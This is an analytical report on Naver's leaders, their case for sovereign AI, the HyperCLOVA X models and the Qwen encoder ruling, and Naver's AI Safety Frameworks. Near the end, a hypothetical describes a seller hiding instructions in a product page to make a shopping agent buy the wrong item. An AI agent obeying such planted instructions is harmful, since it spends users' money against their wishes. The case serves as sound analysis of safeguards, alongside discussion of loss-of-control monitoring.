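# Naver's leadership and its stance on AI safety and sovereign AI

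## Who leads Naver, and what do they say about AI?

Naver is South Korea's largest internet company. It runs the country's leading search engine, along with shopping, payment, web-comic and cloud services, and develops the HyperCLOVA X large language models. *Naver's internal shakeup spurs backlash as founder returns* (The Chosun Ilbo, 2025) traces the business to a 1997 in-house venture at Samsung SDS, the Samsung group's computing-services company, while Naver gives 1999 as its founding year. Naver (2026) put its 2025 sales at 12.04 trillion won, about $8.2 billion, which is large for a Korean company but small for the industry. In remarks Naver published in November 2025, its founder, Lee Hae-jin, estimated the company's market value and research spending at roughly one-hundredth of those of the global technology giants.

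Naver is unusual in having kept its home search market. Fortune (2024) reported that Naver held 59% of Korean search in September 2023 and Google 31%, although Google's revenue was about 40 times Naver's. Lee explained how in a June 2025 talk in Silicon Valley, which Naver excerpted. Google's early results drew mostly on English pages, so Korean searchers found little, and Naver got its users to write the missing pages. On its Knowledge iN service, one person posts a question, another answers from experience, and the search engine shows that answer to anyone who looks for the same thing. Blogs and the discussion groups that Naver calls Cafés added more. By November 2025 Lee was also crediting early investment in technology, combining search with shopping, and alliances with other firms. This is the founder's own account, and we can't tell from market share which cause mattered most. But it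 explains how he thinks about AI. He thinks rival search engines ended up with similar algorithms and were set apart by their data, and he expects the same of language models.

Naver's leaders use the phrase "sovereign AI" for what they want to build and sell. KED Global's *Naver to build sovereign AI, says founder Lee after return* (2025) defined it as a nation's ability to produce AI that fits its own values, regulations and interests. Choi Soo-yeon, Naver's chief executive, has described it as a model that knows a country's language and culture from the inside, rather than one that resembles a fluent foreigner. Others at the company stress ownership of the technology, the data and the talent. A model can have cultural fit without local control, or the reverse. If an American company tuned a model until it knew Korean history well, Koreans would still have no say over its price or its next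 version. A model owned entirely by a Korean company could also know little about Korea.

### The chair, the chief executive and the cloud subsidiary

Lee stepped down as chair of Naver's board in 2017 and as a director a year later, then worked on its overseas business as global investment officer. On 26 March 2025 shareholders voted him back onto the board, which elected him chair the same day. Naver (2025) said the directors wanted someone who could set a long-term course through the shift to AI. Choi, chief executive since 2022, received a second term at the same meetings and still held the post in early November 2026. The company made "On-Service AI" the focus of her second term, meaning it would build its AI into the search, shopping and other services it already runs.

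Formally, Choi manages Naver and Lee supports her. The Asia Business Daily's *Chairman Lee Hae-jin* (2025) reports that after the March 2025 meeting Lee said he would trust the younger managers and engineers, and Choi said management now had full responsibility for global investment. Later reporting suggests Lee has taken a more active role. The Chosun Ilbo attributed a broad reorganisation to him, including a seven-level staff grading system tied to pay. He also brought back Choi In-hyuk, a longtime associate who had stepped down as an executive over a bullying case that led to an employee's suicide, and some staff objected strongly. In July 2026, *AI가 깨운 '은둔의 경영자'···네이버 이해진, 경영 전면서 광폭 행보* (정, 2026), published by the Korean news site Newsway, described a once reclusive founder at the front of management, on a trip to Toronto and Silicon Valley. Choi appears to run the services and the AI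 inside them, while Lee sets the direction and handles the biggest alliances.

The models come from a subsidiary, Naver Cloud, which also sells computing and AI to companies and governments. Its chief executive is Kim Yu-won, a statistician by training who became co-head in September 2022 and sole head in 2023, according to KoreaWho's *Kim Yu-won* (2025). He has also led its military AI task force since June 2026, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Naver Cloud Establishes Dedicated Military AI Organization Led by CEO Yuwon Kim*. Sung Nak-ho, who was the technical lead when Naver presented HyperCLOVA X in 2023, heads large-scale AI at Naver Cloud.

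It is harder to tell how freely the subsidiary acts. Naver's union argued in August 2026 that headquarters holds the real power over pay, bonuses and working arrangements at its affiliates, according to *네이버 노조 "실제 운영 구조 맞춰 본사-모회사 통합교섭 해야"* (안, 2026) in ZDNet Korea. The union had a reason to stress central control because it wanted the parent company to bargain for the whole group, and control over pay may not extend to model design.

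### Lee's argument for many models

On 21 May 2024, Lee made his fullest statement on AI safety at the AI Seoul Summit, an international meeting hosted by South Korea and Britain. Naver published its own account the next day. Lee began by saying that a search engine gives users many results to choose from, while an AI model usually gives one specific answer. He thought this reduced choice would affect children and teenagers most, and he called it a critical matter for AI safety.

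He then turned to society as a whole. If a few AI models dominate, he argued, people's view of their own history and culture will be limited to what those models tell them, and that view will shape what they do next. He quoted the line from George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* that whoever controls the past controls the future. He concluded that the world needs many models, with different perspectives and an understanding of each region's circumstances, and said that Naver would help other countries have their own sovereign AI. In the same speech, he announced the company's AI Safety Framework, its rules for assessing AI risk.

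In The Korea Times' English wording, in *Naver founder calls for different AI models to reflect cultural diversity*, Lee's first step is that AI leaves people no choice but to accept its answer. That is too strong, since a user can ask for other views or ask another model. Naver's wording, that AI narrows the range, is easier to defend because it assumes only that most people stop at the first answer, which is plausible. Lee gave no measurements of how often people stop there or how much foreign models distort Korean history.

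He later argued for the same conclusion with a different emphasis. In March 2025 he said it was "very sad" that the world used only one or two search engines and one or two AIs, and he described Naver's mission as contributing to the diversity of the internet. He no longer mentioned children or Orwell, and focused instead on competition with Google. In San Francisco in July 2026, while announcing $10 billion of investment from the chipmaker Nvidia and the asset manager Brookfield, he made an argument about power as well as culture. He said that Naver's dream was not an internet and AI that one or two groups dominate and steer, and that diversity requires several AIs for each country, group and person (정, 2026, *이해진 "엔비디아·브룩필드, 네이버에 14.6조원 투자⋯새로운 도약 계기"*, iNews24).

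Lee has said little in public about dangers of AI other than dominance. In the published accounts of his talks in Seoul, Silicon Valley and San Francisco, he does not discuss people using AI to build weapons or systems escaping human control. When he speaks of a crisis, he generally means Naver's competitive position. He is generally eager about the technology. The Asia Business Daily's *Lee Hae-jin, Returning to Naver, Makes Public Appearance* (2025) quotes in its headline his call to ride the AI wave boldly, from a lecture at a hospital forum in March 2025.

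### Choi on access and use

Choi has made Lee's argument too. At a business forum on Jeju island in July 2024, she said that search users can weigh several documents while AI users will mostly see one answer, and that nothing in the world has only one answer. Her speeches since then have focused instead on who gets to use AI and what they gain from it.

At the AI Action Summit in Paris on 11 February 2025, Choi spoke in a plenary session on sustainable AI. According to Naver, she and Sundar Pichai, head of Google's parent company Alphabet, were the only business executives on the panel. Her theme was again diversity, but in Naver's summary of the talk she used the word differently from Lee, who had meant a variety of models and cultures. She meant the variety of sellers, writers, artists and users on Naver's own services, whom AI would connect more precisely. Her examples were a tool that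 recommends web comics, another that helps artists colour them, and shopping software that infers what a customer wants. She presented Naver as an additional option in the world's supply of AI only at the end. Recommendation systems like Naver's can widen what people see or narrow it, which was Lee's worry in Seoul, and the summary doesn't cover how Naver would tell which was happening.

At the SusHi Tech conference in Tokyo on 27 April 2026, Choi said that Naver's AI was not only about larger and more advanced models. It should also give users better services, help small businesses and creators grow, and let each country keep its digital sovereignty, according to Naver Labs's *Shaping the Infrastructure of Future Cities* (2026). The main example was CareCall, which uses HyperCLOVA X to check on the welfare of elderly people. The Japanese city of Izumo uses it for these checks and to prepare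 for disasters, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Suyeon Choi* (2026). Choi spoke of balancing the technology's growth against social responsibility, but did not say what Naver would give up when the two conflict.

Choi was more specific at a German business conference in Seoul on 31 October 2026, where she spoke with Roland Busch of the engineering group Siemens. She said industrial AI would reach its tipping point when even small firms could use it easily, because the gains of single companies would only then raise the productivity of a whole industry. She also said that as AI takes over more work, the people who check and judge its results become more important. 박 (2026), in *네이버 최수연 "中企까지 AI 활용할 때 산업 티핑포인트 올 것"*, for ZDNet Korea, reported that she measured success by whether the AI solved an actual problem on site and how well people used the time it saved.

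Lee warns that too few organisations build AI, while Choi warns that too few people benefit from it. Their jobs and audiences explain some of this difference, since speakers at a trade conference are expected to discuss productivity. But the difference matters in practice, because Choi's aim does not require a Korean model. A small manufacturer in Korea gains from cheap and reliable AI wherever it comes from. Human checking is the nearest thing to a safety measure in any of these speeches, and it is as necessary with a Korean model as with a foreign one.

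### Does a greater number of models make AI safer?

Lee argues for more models because an AI gives its user a single answer, but a Korean teenager who puts a question to a Korean model also gets one answer. Naver itself moved towards single answers in March 2025, when it added AI Briefing, which summarises content for the user, to its search engine. A national model could also replace a foreign bias with an official one. In Orwell's novel the ruling party controls the past, and a government that commissions its own AI is closer to that picture than a foreign search company is. The best reply is Lee's July 2026 version of the argument, in which each country and each person has several AIs. People could then compare answers, much as he says Koreans have done by using both Naver and Google. That answers the objection only where foreign and domestic models compete freely, which sovereign AI does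 not guarantee.

Misuse is a harder case for him. Someone who wants help with a biochemical weapon needs only one model that will provide it, so each new capable model adds another set of safeguards that must hold. Loss of control, the risk that AI systems act against human interests in ways people cannot stop, is a similarly hard case. Knowledge of Korean culture does nothing to prevent it, and competition among more developers may lead them to rush.

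There are two serious replies. The first is that if one or two systems dominate, a hidden fault or an owner with bad intentions would affect everybody at once, whereas independent models offer a fallback. This is a strong argument about concentrated power but a much weaker one about misuse. It also depends on the models being independent, and Naver said in July 2026 that it would base HyperCLOVA X on open models from Nvidia, so it might share faults with other systems built on them. The second reply is that a sovereign model adds little danger when stronger ones already exist. Lee conceded in The Asia Business Daily's *Lee Haejin* (2025) that Naver trails the United States and China, but this defence weakens as Naver's models improve. The diversity Lee wants is a remedy for cultural bias and, in part, for concentrated power, but Naver needs other measures for the most severe risks.

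His forecast weakens even his cultural argument. If language models converge and data becomes the main difference between them, as he predicts, good Korean data might give a foreign model most of the cultural understanding he wants. The argument from control would remain, because a country that rents its AI can lose access to it or find that the owner has changed it. That argument is respectable, but it is not the one he made at the summit in Seoul.

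Sovereign AI closely matches Naver's commercial interest, and Choi has been candid about this. In Naver's *CEO Choi Soo-yeon takes part in panel discussion* (2024), she said on Jeju that sovereign AI was the answer to the company's "intense contemplation" of how to compete with the technology giants. In The Asia Business Daily's *Interview with Sung Nakho, Executive Vice President of Naver Cloud* (2025), Sung described a plan to export whole AI systems to countries that do not want to depend on the United States or on large corporations, and named Thailand and Saudi Arabia as partners. He also argued that South Korea should loosen its data rules if it wants sovereign AI. Kim told reporters in May 2026 that European officials increasingly wanted direct control of their data and infrastructure, and that interest in Korean technology was growing as a result, according to Lee (2026) in DigitalToday.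 Customers that buy on these terms may come to depend on Naver instead of an American supplier.

None of this makes the argument false. Google has an equal interest in the view that one excellent model can serve everyone, and Lee was building a Korean alternative to foreign search decades before anyone sold sovereign AI. A smaller supplier also has less power over its customers, particularly if it leaves them with the skills and data to continue without it. Naver's foreign contracts would be better evidence than its speeches, because they would show whether customers may keep and modify the model and whether they can switch suppliers.

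## Can Naver's own models compete with American and Chinese ones?

Naver's models compete well with foreign models of similar size, especially in Korean, but they are far behind the best American and Chinese systems in general ability. How much this gap matters depends on the job. Naver's case for HyperCLOVA X is strongest for customers like a public agency that wants Korean documents summarised on its own computers, rather than a company that wants an AI to write complicated software.

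### The case for a Korean model

Naver's *HyperCLOVA X THINK* (2025) argues that global models have vast knowledge but struggle with Korean nuance and context. *HyperCLOVA X 32B Think* (2026), a technical report on a model with about 32 billion parameters, describes the company's remedy. Naver's engineers found that a filter for good English educational pages threw away useful Korean ones, such as game guides, consumer reviews and travel guides. They trained a Korean filter instead, which judged quality correctly 87% of the time on one data set, against 69% for its predecessor. Good Korean text was still scarce, so they also used language models to rewrite documents and generate new ones. The new filter is adapted from a Qwen model made by the Chinese company Alibaba, so Naver drew on foreign work even to select its Korean data.

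Naver also tries to reduce the computing needed to process Korean. Language models read text in pieces called tokens, and more tokens mean more computing. Most tokenizers, the programs that divide text into tokens, suit English and split Korean into too many pieces. Naver's team replaced the rules for Korean letters in an English-centred tokenizer with rules that follow the meaningful parts of Korean words. Each token now covers 2.15 Korean characters on average, against 1.56 for a 2022 OpenAI tokenizer, so a passage of 1,000 characters takes about 465 tokens instead of 641. But the new tokenizer handles English slightly worse and computer code noticeably worse. Newer foreign tokenizers may have narrowed the gap in Korean.

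Naver's models can also give Korean organisations more control. *Korea's Trillion-Dollar Sovereign AI Investment* (Kan, Wang and Patel, 2026) points out that the US government temporarily banned Anthropic's Fable 5 model and delayed releases by OpenAI. A Korean organisation that runs HyperCLOVA X on its own machines can't lose access to it that way. Naver lets anyone download the weights of its SEED models and use them commercially, subject to conditions.

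### How the scores compare

Naver tested 32B Think against similarly sized models from Alibaba and the Korean conglomerate LG. The scores are from January 2026 and now outdated, but they show where the model was strong.

| Test | Subject | HyperCLOVA X 32B Think | LG EXAONE 4.0 32B | Alibaba Qwen3-VL 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KoBALT | Korean grammar and usage | 50.6 | 48.3 | 21.1 (39.1) |
| HAERAE | Korean culture and vocabulary | 87.4 | 64.3 | 51.5 (72.9) |
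| CLIcK | Korean culture and common sense | 75.2 | 73.1 | 62.4 (72.3) |
| KMMLU | Korean professional exams | 71.3 | 75.2 | 47.4 (72.1) |
| MMLU | English general knowledge | 87.7 | 89.9 | 71.5 (89.5) |
| HellaSwag | English common sense | 57.2 | 65.7 | 62.1 |

Naver's table gives Qwen a second, higher score in brackets on several tests. The gap may come from formatting, because the testers used a program to find the answer in each response and marked the response wrong if the program found none. With Qwen's higher scores, Naver keeps its lead in Korean language and culture but loses it on the professional exams. This fits quite well with the company's argument that Korean data helped most with specifically Korean knowledge.

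Naver's lead over LG was also shrinking. THE AI's *Looking at Naver's reasoning AI report card* reported June 2025 KoBALT scores of 48.9 for Naver's earlier THINK model and 33.0 for LG's model. Seven months later, LG's newer model was about two points behind, although the test conditions may have differed.

The team also compared 32B Think with OpenAI's much larger GPT-5.1 on simulated customer-service tasks, in which another AI plays the customer. When GPT-4.1 played the customer, Naver's model completed 65% of the telecom tasks and GPT-5.1 completed 81%. When GPT-5.1 played the customer, Naver's model rose to 92% and GPT-5.1 stayed at 81%. Because the result depends so much on which model plays the customer, it is weak evidence that either model is better.

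HyperCLOVA X SEED Think is a capable small model, but calling it comparable to leading global models was too generous. When it released the model, Naver (2025) cited the evaluation company Artificial Analysis as placing it in a range comparable to theirs. Opper's *HyperCLOVA X SEED Think (32B)*, a page that republishes Artificial Analysis's scores, ranks it 263rd of 526 models. It scored 87% on the telecom tasks but 14% on reasoning over long documents and 6% on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test of expert knowledge.

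Another Korean company, a start-up with fewer than 30 people, has since come closer. In September 2026, Kan and colleagues judged its Motif 3 to be the best open model in the world outside China. They estimated its total computing cost at about $15 million, so small budgets do not fully explain why Naver trails.

### The Qwen encoder dispute

The South Korean government announced the Independent AI Foundation Model project in June 2025. Kan and colleagues put its budget at about $350 million. Fifteen consortia applied, and in August the government chose five, led by Naver Cloud, LG AI Research, SK Telecom, NC AI and the start-up Upstage. It planned to narrow the five to two by the end of 2026.

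According to The Asia Business Daily's *Naver Also Faces Controversy Over 'Independent AI Project' Eligibility*, entrants had to design and pre-train a model from scratch in Korea rather than fine-tune a foreign one, and the model had to be free of licensing problems. The government wanted protection in case a foreign supplier suddenly raised its prices or withdrew its licence.

Naver Cloud released two models under the project on 29 December 2025. HyperCLOVA X SEED 8B Omni takes in and produces text, images and sound. HyperCLOVA X SEED 32B Think is a reasoning model that can also interpret images. Within days, developers reported that the weights of 32B Think's vision encoder closely matched those of an encoder from Alibaba's Qwen family, based on cosine similarity and Pearson correlation.

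Cosine similarity treats each set of weights as a long list of numbers, *a* and *b*, and measures whether the lists point in the same direction:

cos(*a*, *b*) = Σ*aᵢbᵢ* / (√Σ*aᵢ*² × √Σ*bᵢ*²)

A value of 1 means the numbers are all proportional, and 0 means they have no alignment. Training normally starts from random numbers, so two networks trained separately on the same task usually end up near 0. A value near 1 across hundreds of millions of weights is strong evidence of a shared origin.

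Cosine similarity can be misleading when all the numbers are close to the same value. The lists (1, 1.1, 0.9) and (1.1, 0.9, 1) have a cosine of 0.99 even though they rise and fall in different places. Pearson correlation, which first subtracts each list's average, gives −0.5. Upstage had just faced a similar accusation, and its accuser apologised after a public check found errors in the statistics, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Controversy Over 'From Scratch' Standards for Proprietary AI Models*.

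By 6 January, Naver had acknowledged using the encoder, so its case no longer depended on statistics. Press reports called the encoder "Qwen 2.4", but Naver's engineers name Qwen2.5-VL in their report. Some English articles also called the Naver model "32B Sync", probably a mistranslation of "Think".

Naver Cloud said it had its own vision technology but had chosen a proven, standard encoder to make the whole system more stable. It compared the language model to a brain and the encoder to an optic nerve, and said it could replace the encoder later. Critics replied that the encoder also picks out what matters in an image, which in Naver Cloud's comparison is partly the brain's work.

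The ministry of science ruled on 15 January, after scoring the teams on benchmarks (40 points), expert assessment (35) and user feedback (25). LG came first with 90.2, against an average of 79.7, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Fate Determined by Originality Criteria* (2026). The ministry had planned to remove one team but removed two, NC AI and Naver Cloud. DigitalToday reported that Naver had passed the benchmarks but failed on originality.

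Vice Minister Ryu Je-myung said that a team could use an open design but had to clear its weights and retrain them. In a briefing published by Inven Global as *LG AI Tops Korea's Sovereign AI Project* (2026), he said Naver had used existing weights for its video and audio encoders "as-is". He added that Naver had not asked about this in advance and that the other teams had met the requirement. Ha Jung-woo, a former Naver executive, was the president's senior AI secretary at the time. Naver had ten days to object but said the same day that it respected the decision and was not considering another attempt.

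The ministry's account doesn't fully match Naver's. Ryu described the encoder weights as frozen, meaning that training left them unchanged, but Naver's engineers write that they kept training the vision encoder to teach it Korean landmarks and lettering. *HyperCLOVA X 8B Omni* (2026) does describe a frozen audio encoder, which began from OpenAI's Whisper speech model. The difference would not have changed the outcome for Naver, because further training of Alibaba's weights is still not training from scratch.

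There is a good case that the ruling was harsh. The encoder appears to make up less than 2% of the model's parameters, far below the estimate of about 12% from industry sources quoted in *The Asia Business Daily*. *HyperCLOVAX SEED Text Think 32B hf*, a developer's description of a text-only copy, lists about 600 million parameters for the encoder and 33 billion for the language model. A ministry official had also admitted on 7 January that there were no specific criteria for "from scratch". The risk of losing the licence was modest too, since Naver already had the weights and Ryu accepted that the open-source licence posed no problem.

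But Naver had promoted its model on its independence and its ability to process images and sound. Its December announcement described a strategy "built from the ground up". At the public presentation, Sung Nak-ho said that existing language models had never seen, heard or touched the real world, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Beyond "Book-Smart LLMs"*. The day before the ruling, Naver's *HyperCLOVA X OMNI* (2026) defined sovereign AI as "independently developing and operating" AI that understands a nation. After that, Naver could hardly treat the components that process images and sound as minor parts. The ruling on the entry was fair, but it is little evidence of whether Naver could have built an encoder.

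### Naver's models since the ruling

In June 2026, Naver's *Seeing and hearing the field for ourselves* presented a vision encoder with 637 million parameters that the company's engineers had trained from scratch on Korean and English images and captions. They then connected the encoder to a language model to train it to read small text and notice detail, and removed the language model afterwards. They also trained an audio encoder on about 1,000 hours of speech.

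Naver used the two encoders in HyperCLOVA X SEED 4B, a model small enough for drones and tactical vehicles. It beat 8B Omni, which is twice its size, on every test that Naver reported. The largest gain, 52 points on a visual mathematics test, can't all be due to the encoder, because Naver also trained SEED 4B, but not 8B Omni, on problems with checkable answers. Among small models, SEED 4B is competitive with Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-4B. It scored higher on visual mathematics, 66.6 to 62.8, and lower on reading documents, 92.9 to 95.0.

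Naver demonstrated SEED 4B to military researchers by having it mark objects in drone footage, compare satellite images and analyse a war scenario. It argued that buyers in such settings can trust a model only if the developer used its own technology to build it. Five months earlier, Naver had defended its use of another developer's encoder as good engineering.

Naver has not released the large model that would test it against the leading models. *네이버 차세대 AI 모델, '사용량 1위' 中 넘어 글로벌 주도권 잡는다* (현, 2026) reported in June that Naver Cloud was building a HyperCLOVA X with 500 billion parameters for the second half of the year, to compete with Chinese models that perform well at a low price. At the time, six of the ten most used models on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models, were Chinese, and none was Korean. On 30 October, Naver told ZDNet Korea that it was still enlarging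 the model but gave no release date.

Naver has had more success with its own users. AI Tab, its conversational search service, fully launched in June with a search model that engineers adapted from HyperCLOVA X to run faster. Choi Soo-yeon told investors in August that the service had passed 10 million monthly users, according to ZDNet Korea. That shows Naver can run its own AI for a mass audience, but not that its answers are better than a foreign rival's, because Naver could offer the service to people who already used its search engine.

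The government also became a customer again in September 2026, when it chose a Naver Cloud consortium of 33 organisations to build a cybersecurity model. ZDNet Korea reported that the consortium would build on two models in parallel, strengthening HyperCLOVA X for defence and LG's EXAONE for attack, with a final size of about 700 billion parameters. The consortium has about 830 terabytes of operating data from power, finance, telecoms and other organisations. Naver had already started training on 4,000 of its own Nvidia B200 chips. 장 (2026), in *2000억 투입한 네이버, '보파모'로 사업보국 실현*, valued those chips at about 200 billion won and reported that Naver said it committed them because Korea needs a model it can use in a national crisis without relying on foreign ones.

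This is a stronger case for sovereign AI than cultural fit, since a country under attack cannot wait for a foreign company's permission. It also carries more risk. The consortium plans to release its work as open source, while Anthropic restricts its strongest cybersecurity model to vetted organisations. If the release includes the attack model, criminals could download it too, and Naver could not take it back.

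### The Nvidia alliance

Naver's largest AI plans are now for data centres. In June 2026 it announced an alliance with Nvidia. *네이버-엔비디아, 초대형 AI 인프라 '동맹'…유럽·중동 소버린 공략한다* (한, 2026) reported that Naver finds sites and builds and runs the centres, Nvidia supplies chips and finds customers, and they share the risk. The first site is Naver's existing centre in Sejong. The partners plan to start 55 megawatts of capacity in the first half of 2027, reach 100 by the end of that year and 200 in 2028, and eventually build a gigawatt. Nvidia has also agreed to buy new Naver shares. None of this capacity is running yet, and Choi expects the first revenue in 2027.

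Naver Cloud was the first Korean company to join the coalition that develops Nvidia's open Nemotron models, ZDNet Korea reported. On 9 November, Nvidia vice president Jonathan Cohen said that Naver was combining Nemotron's techniques, software and data sets with Korean and company data, according to iNews24. This should save Naver time and money. But *네이버, 엔비디아 기술로 AI 고도화…"모델 독자성 유지 관건"* (김, 2026) quoted an unnamed Korean industry official who feared that Naver's own skills would weaken and asked who would own jointly developed model weights.

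The ministry's January test is a useful way to judge this. A team can learn from Nvidia's methods and data and still train its own weights from scratch, but if it starts from Nemotron's weights, it does with the core of the model what Naver did with the encoder. Naver's published statements support both possibilities, since it has talked of building on Nvidia's models and also of improving one that it trained from scratch.

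### Sovereign AI as an export

Lee Hae-jin presents the alliance as a way for other countries to build sovereign AI. So far, Naver's foreign business consists mostly of plans and narrower services.

Naver is furthest along in Saudi Arabia. Choi said in August that the country had adopted her joint venture's digital twin platform, a detailed virtual model of its cities, as the single national standard. The venture was still developing a map-based app for release by the end of 2026. In Japan, the city of Izumo already uses the CareCall welfare service. For Thailand, the evidence is Sung's description of a partnership in 2025, which doesn't show that a system is in use. Naver and Nvidia intend to look for government and corporate customers in Europe.

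None of these examples shows a foreign country running its own language model built with Naver's help. A digital map can be valuable to Saudi Arabia without giving it any control over AI. Izumo relies on a foreign company for a useful service, which is the kind of dependence Naver warns Koreans about.

### What remains sovereign?

Naver has Korean data, engineers who have trained language models and encoders from scratch, and data centres in Korea. If a foreign company withdrew an online AI service, customers running HyperCLOVA X on Korean machines could carry on. Even a model that contained foreign weights would keep working, because Naver has its own copy. But Naver could lose access to the next version, and some of the skill needed to make one itself.

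Chips are a harder problem. An American export ban would leave the processors already in Sejong running, but it could stop Naver from replacing or adding to them, and its models would fall further behind each year. Nvidia is also becoming a shareholder in Naver, a source of customers and a partner in model research, so a dispute with Nvidia could now damage several parts of Naver's business at once. Kan and colleagues found that the Korean chip designers Rebellions and FuriosaAI still trail Nvidia in scale, software and availability, which leaves Naver without a domestic supplier of chips for its largest models.

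## What has Naver promised on AI safety, and what do its rules require?

In May 2024 Naver promised not to develop or deploy an AI model if it could not reduce the model's severe risks to a tolerable level. A month later it wrote part of that promise into its first AI Safety Framework (ASF). ASF 2.0, published in July 2026, deals much better with the everyday harms of search and shopping services. But it has no rule about loss of control and no category of system that Naver must not deploy.

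### From ethics principles to the Seoul summit

Naver published five AI Ethics Principles in 2021, promising to develop AI for people, respect diversity, balance reasonable explanation with convenience, design services with safety in mind, and protect privacy and data. Futurium's *AI for people* shows how Naver applied the safety principle to CareCall, its telephone service for elderly people. With the person's consent, the AI asks about sleep, meals and exercise. Staff receive the answers, with emergencies marked so they can respond at once.

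Principles this broad are rarely enough to decide whether a product should launch. In 2022 Naver added a review process called CHEC (Consultation on Human-centered AI's Ethical Considerations), in which the people planning a service discuss its ethical problems with reviewers. In its account of a United Nations event in December 2024, Naver stressed that reviewers must understand how service teams work to be useful to them. CHEC therefore sounds more like advice than a required approval.

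Naver also took part in the first AI Safety Summit, which Britain held at Bletchley Park in November 2023, although the account in Naver (2024) doesn't name the company's representative. Two months later, Naver opened the Future AI Center for safety research.

The most demanding promise came at the AI Seoul Summit on 21 May 2024, where Lee Hae-jin made his case for many models. Naver and 15 other companies adopted the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which cover general-purpose models at least as capable as the most advanced ones. Each company agreed to:

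- assess severe risks before deploying a model and, where appropriate, before and during training
- set thresholds at which a severe risk becomes intolerable unless the company reduces it
- explain how it will keep risks below those thresholds, and what it will do if a model crosses one
- in the extreme, "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all"
- give people inside the company responsibility and resources for this work
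- publish how it carries out the commitments and how outsiders take part

The companies were to publish their frameworks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The commitments are voluntary and each company sets its own thresholds, so the precision of those thresholds matters a great deal. A useful threshold specifies an ability, a test for it and a result that counts as too dangerous. Without all three, outsiders can't tell whether a company has kept its word.

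The next day, Naver also signed the Seoul Corporate Pledge. According to The Asia Business Daily's *"Commitment to Responsible AI Development" ... Global AI Companies' 'Seoul Business Pledge'*, the signatories agreed to work more closely with AI safety institutes and to take measures to identify AI-generated content.

### The 2024 framework

Naver published the ASF on 17 June 2024, almost eight months before the Paris deadline. The Asia Business Daily's *Naver Unveils AI Safety Practice Framework* called it the first attempt of its kind in South Korea. The framework has one tool for loss of control and another for misuse.

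Naver (2024) defines loss of control as "severe disempowerment of the human species". It undertakes to check frontier AI for this risk every three months, and sooner if performance has grown sixfold. Because performance has no single unit, Naver allows the amount of computing used in training to stand in for it. Engineers commonly estimate that amount as

*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of tokens in the training data. A model with 2.45 times the parameters and 2.45 times the data needs about six times the computing. The HyperCLOVA X that Naver Cloud was building in 2026, with 500 billion parameters, is more than 15 times the size of 32B Think. It would pass the sixfold mark even with no extra data, provided it uses all its parameters on every token.

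Training compute is a rough guide to ability. Developers can also improve a model by letting it reason for longer or by training it on a stronger model's answers, and neither has to raise training compute sixfold. The quarterly check partly makes up for this because it happens regardless of compute. The bigger weakness is that Naver said when it would check its models but named no test, no alarming ability and no consequence if it found one. For loss of control, it therefore never set the kind of threshold it had promised in Seoul.

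It is also unclear whether the schedule covers Naver's own models. It applies to "frontier AI", meaning the most capable systems that exist or will soon exist. The English version lists "hyperscale AI" separately and gives it no evaluation cycle. In August 2024 Naver described HyperCLOVA X as both frontier and hyperscale AI. The frontier label was generous then and would be hard to defend now, so Naver could argue that it never had to run the checks.

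In the Korean text, Naver expresses less concern about loss of control. It adds that the risk does not rise steadily with performance, though some people think it could appear once systems become advanced enough. Naver presents its monitoring as a response to that public concern.

For misuse, Naver sorts systems by their purpose and by how much they need safeguards:

| | Low need for safeguards | High need for safeguards |
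|---|---|---|
| General purpose | Deploy, then monitor | Withhold until safeguards reduce the risk |
| Special purpose | Open only to authorised users | Do not deploy |

The English version's example of a special purpose is "biochemical weaponization", which makes the lower-left cell absurd, since nobody should have authorised access to that. The Korean version's example, the development of biochemical substances, makes more sense because a vetted laboratory could be allowed to use a chemistry model that the public could not. Naver also promises to restrict such abilities in its general-purpose models.

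The "do not deploy" cell is the part of Naver's own rules closest to the Seoul promise, but it is narrower because it covers deployment and not development. Naver describes such cases as arising "in theory" and gives no measure of when the need for safeguards becomes high.

### ASF 2.0

Naver published ASF 2.0 on 7 July 2026, and Song Dae-seop, who leads its AI safety policy, presented it in Seoul the next day. Naver (2026) starts from the service rather than the model. It defines nine classes of risk by combining three groups to protect (users, members of society and the "AI service ecosystem") with three things to protect for each group (life and physical safety, economic value, and freedom from unjust discrimination). If an AI recommends a faulty heater that burns its buyer, that is a risk to a user's physical safety. If an AI makes a small shop's products hard to find, that is presumably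 a risk to economic value in the ecosystem, although Naver doesn't define that group.

Naver then uses an impact matrix to decide how much care a service needs. The matrix's "special domain" covers the areas that South Korea's AI Basic Act treats as high-impact. If a service in this domain could have a large effect on people, Naver assesses its impact before launch and keeps evaluating it afterwards. If the likely effect is small, Naver only has to prepare suitable safeguards in advance. The same applies to ordinary services with a broad scope. Ordinary services with a narrow scope need basic safeguards, and Naver deals with further problems after launch.

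The matrix and Naver's explanation of it don't quite match. In the matrix, breadth of use decides the level for ordinary services, while in the explanation a high expected impact is enough to raise it. An app that picks mountain routes for a few hundred hikers is narrow in use, but a bad route could kill someone, so its level depends on which version the reviewer follows.

CHEC 2.0, the new version of the ethics review, also covers safety and runs from planning until after launch. 박 (2026) reported in *이용자 보호로 개념 확장…네이버, 'AI 안전성 체계 2.0' 공개* that Naver said it had put AI Tab, its conversational search service, through the process from design to release. An AI Safety Center, which Naver set up in March 2026 under its chief corporate responsibility officer, guides and trains the service teams. The board has the final say through its risk management committee.

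The board had the final say in 2024 as well. Naver has since added a permanent team for the daily work, whereas the 2024 ASF relied on the Future AI Center to bring departments together for discussion. Naver calls the new centre independent, but it is part of management, and Naver doesn't give it the power to stop a launch on its own.

### A shopping agent under both versions

Suppose Naver builds a shopping agent on a model licensed from a foreign developer. The agent compares offers, reads reviews and pays with the user's stored card. A dishonest seller could trick the agent into buying the wrong thing by hiding instructions in a product page.

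Under the 2024 ASF, Naver would ask whether the licensed model counts as frontier AI. If so, it should check the model for loss-of-control risk each quarter, and again if the supplier releases a version with six times the performance. Naver might have to guess when that happens, because suppliers often keep their training compute secret. On misuse risk, the agent is general-purpose but has a high need for safeguards, because it can spend people's money. Naver could not release the agent until it had reduced the risk, perhaps by making it ask for approval before every payment.

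Under ASF 2.0, Naver would identify who the agent could harm and how. Users could lose money because of the hidden instructions or receive a dangerous product. Small sellers could lose sales if the agent favours large ones, and some groups of customers might see worse offers than others. Shopping is an ordinary domain, but the agent has a broad scope, so Naver would have to prepare safeguards before launch. The service team would go through CHEC 2.0 with the AI Safety Center, then keep testing the agent and collecting complaints.

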